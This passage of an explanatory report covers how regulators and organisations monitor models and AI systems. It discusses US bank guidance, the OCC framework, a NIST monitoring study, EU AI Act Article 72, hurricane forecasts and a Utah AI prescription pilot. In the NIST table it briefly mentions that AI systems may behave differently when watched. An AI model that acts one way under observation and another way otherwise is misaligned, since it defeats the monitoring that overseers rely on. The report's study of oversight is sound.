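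The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had trouble changing a stress test that it had written into a formal regulation. This supports part of the case for general principles, which avoid that problem.

It is harder to argue that leaving out generative AI helps banks. In October 2025 the CBA (2025), a trade group for consumer banks, had asked the government to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI. Instead, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers must now sort out many of their concerns themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI.

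A related dispute is over how readily examiners may criticize a bank. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make this harder, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was concerned about AI-related risks in general, but the same argument applies to model monitoring. Regulators can in principle call a practice unsafe before it causes losses, but the danger is much easier to prove afterwards, when a lender may already have made thousands more loans of the same kind.

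Loans made under the new guidance are less than eight months old, so it is too early to tell from their defaults whether banks have become less careful.

State regulators may make up for some of the reduced federal attention to smaller banks. They supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners can use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

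### The promised request for information

In April 2026 the regulators also promised a request for information, a formal call for public evidence and opinions. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they planned to issue it "in the near future" and to ask in particular about generative and agentic AI. In September, Pape still said the agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

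Without waiting for new guidance, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

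The most detailed follow-up came on 4 November 2026, when the OCC, acting alone, gave its examiners a framework for what it now calls "super intelligence", a term an executive order had introduced for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic program that can start payments may therefore deserve more attention than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

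Banks may also consider whether a decision can be reversed, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This is a useful test for forecasts too, because Cisco and Zillow lost the most on purchases they could not undo. For riskier systems, a bank may plan and rehearse how to detect a failure, contain it and suspend the system. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, so these steps are optional.

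### NIST's study of AI monitoring

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has studied the practical difficulties of monitoring AI. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. The participants included experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from universities and industry. The researchers sorted the results into six categories of monitoring:

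| Category | Question | A reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable answers to check its output against |
| Operations | Does it provide a consistent service? | Records scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research on how people and AI affect each other |
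| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Systems that may behave differently when watched |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Complex policies that keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

Functionality monitoring is the type of monitoring closest to checking a forecast. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Others said organizations needed to set a baseline for normal performance and a threshold for investigating departures from it. Methods such as CUSUM don't work without that baseline.

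Another problem was getting the outcomes needed to check a model, which one paper in the review describes as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants also found it hard to track performance over long periods and to keep up with rapid releases from vendors. Some said incentives were weak because customers may not want to pay for monitoring and companies gain little by reporting incidents.

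Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published examples, so their study doesn't show how often monitoring fails or which remedy works best. It does suggest that many organizations using AI lack things the 2011 bank guidance assumed, such as known outcomes and an agreed range of acceptable errors.

### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to monitor those systems after they go on sale. A provider must write a monitoring plan and collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. IBM, which sells software for managing AI, says the purpose of such monitoring is to detect "performance drift or unintended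 harm".

Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

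The list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, so Article 72 could cover a modern version of the mortgage models that failed in 2008. It would not cover Cisco's order forecasts, Target's stock planning or Zillow's offers.

Article 72 also depends on cooperation between companies. If a provider sells a credit model to 50 lenders, only the lenders find out who defaults. The article lets the provider use data from its customers, but it doesn't specify how quickly they must supply outcomes or how large a fall in accuracy should lead to action.

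### Why AI decision systems are harder to monitor

A firm can compare a demand model's forecasts with sales. An AI system that handles loan applications might read documents, ask for missing ones, recommend a decision and write to the applicant, and it can do some of these tasks well and others badly. Suppose it handles 10,000 applications a month. In May it makes 200 mistakes, including five serious ones, such as giving an applicant a false reason for a refusal. In June it makes 150 mistakes, including 30 serious ones. Its error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, but serious mistakes have increased sixfold. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause major harm.

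These systems can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose that a system approves a certain borderline application 70% of the time. If a tester submits it once in May and once in June, the chance of getting two different answers is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

even if nothing has changed. To detect a real change, the tester has to submit the same application many times, or submit many applications.

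A firm knows whether anyone has altered its own demand model, but it may not know whether a vendor has updated a system it supplies. To distinguish a vendor's update from a change in conditions or customers, the firm can run the same set of old cases through the system every week. If the typical answers change, the vendor has probably changed the system. If they stay the same but results for new customers get worse, the conditions or the mix of customers have probably changed. The old cases won't reveal changes in how the system handles situations they don't include.

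The 2011 guidance told banks to check vendor models against the bank's own outcomes, and to expect vendors to monitor their models and disclose the results. SR 26-2 still recommends that banks monitor vendor models, but acknowledges that vendors may not share their code, data or methods. Four federal regulators are now rewriting their separate guidance on vendors, which will also be non-binding. The public can comment until 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

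Many organizations may also rely on the same AI system. If ten lenders use separate models, each with an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, all ten will almost certainly not fail in the same year. If they share one model, the chance that all ten are affected is 5%. Credit ratings caused this problem before 2008, when one mistaken assumption affected thousands of securities. Both versions of the bank guidance advise banks to consider errors that could affect several of their models at once, but a bank can't easily find out how many of its competitors use the same vendor. Regulators can get this information, and Anand and colleagues report that regulators are paying more attention to banks' dependence on outside technology providers.

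Sharing a system could also make changes easier to detect. A hundred lenders that each make 25 loans a month would together make 300 loans in about four days, while one lender alone would take a year. They would still have to wait to see which loans defaulted. They would also have to share those outcomes, and Rao and colleagues found that arrangements for sharing information about AI systems are still immature.

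### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center is well placed to monitor AI because it learns the outcome of a five-day forecast five days later. It compares AI forecasts, other models' forecasts and its own official ones with what storms did. The center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). AFP also reported that this model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

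A rise in a model's error from one season to the next doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less reliable, because some storms are harder to predict than others. Comparing models on the same storms helps to separate the two explanations. Here are invented average errors for three-day forecasts of a storm's position:

| | Last season | This season | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 200 km | 280 km | 40% |
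| Physics-based model | 230 km | 250 km | 9% |

If both errors had risen by 40%, the likely reason would be a season of difficult storms. Here the AI model has also become worse relative to the other one, which could mean that storms no longer resemble those it learned from. The difference could also be due to chance, because a season has few storms and forecasts for the same storm often go wrong together.

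The physics-based model is therefore worth running even in years when the AI model beats it. It uses physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will move, so it depends less on past storms and is less likely to fail in the same way as the AI model. The official forecast is a weaker check because the forecasters who write it have already seen the AI model's prediction.

Averages can still hide a change that affects only some storms. If the AI model began to miss storms that strengthen unusually fast, its average error might barely rise, although those storms can be the most dangerous. To detect the problem, the center would have to score those storms separately and might need several seasons to collect enough of them.

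### Prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Under the staged oversight the article describes, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

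This schedule is a sensible way to find common mistakes before they affect many people, but it is less effective for rare ones. If the AI makes a particular mistake with 1% of patients, the chance that it doesn't occur among the first 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That chance falls below 1% after 500 patients, but by then some may already have used the wrong treatment.

The first 500 cases also can't show how the system will perform if conditions change later. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and the share of bad ones rises from 1% to 5%. The chance that a week's sample contains no bad ones is then 0.95^20, or about 36%. Three weeks of samples would very probably include at least one, but a single bad prescription would not prove that anything had changed, because one would turn up about every five weeks even at the old rate.

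A physician who sees only what the AI saw would miss some changes. For example, patients might learn which answers get them the treatment they want, much as borrowers and issuers learned to satisfy credit models. Examining a few randomly chosen patients in person could reveal this. If the company updated the AI, the earlier reviews would be weak evidence about the new version, so it would be safer to restart the count from the first patient.

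A treatment could also become less effective, for instance because bacteria have become resistant to an antibiotic on the list. This is relationship drift, and reviewers could detect it only by following up with patients, because the prescriptions would still look correct. Acne treatments can take about 12 weeks to show their full effect. If the service took on more than about 40 patients a week, it would reach its 500th patient, and the lightest level of review, before anyone knew how well the first patients' treatment had worked.
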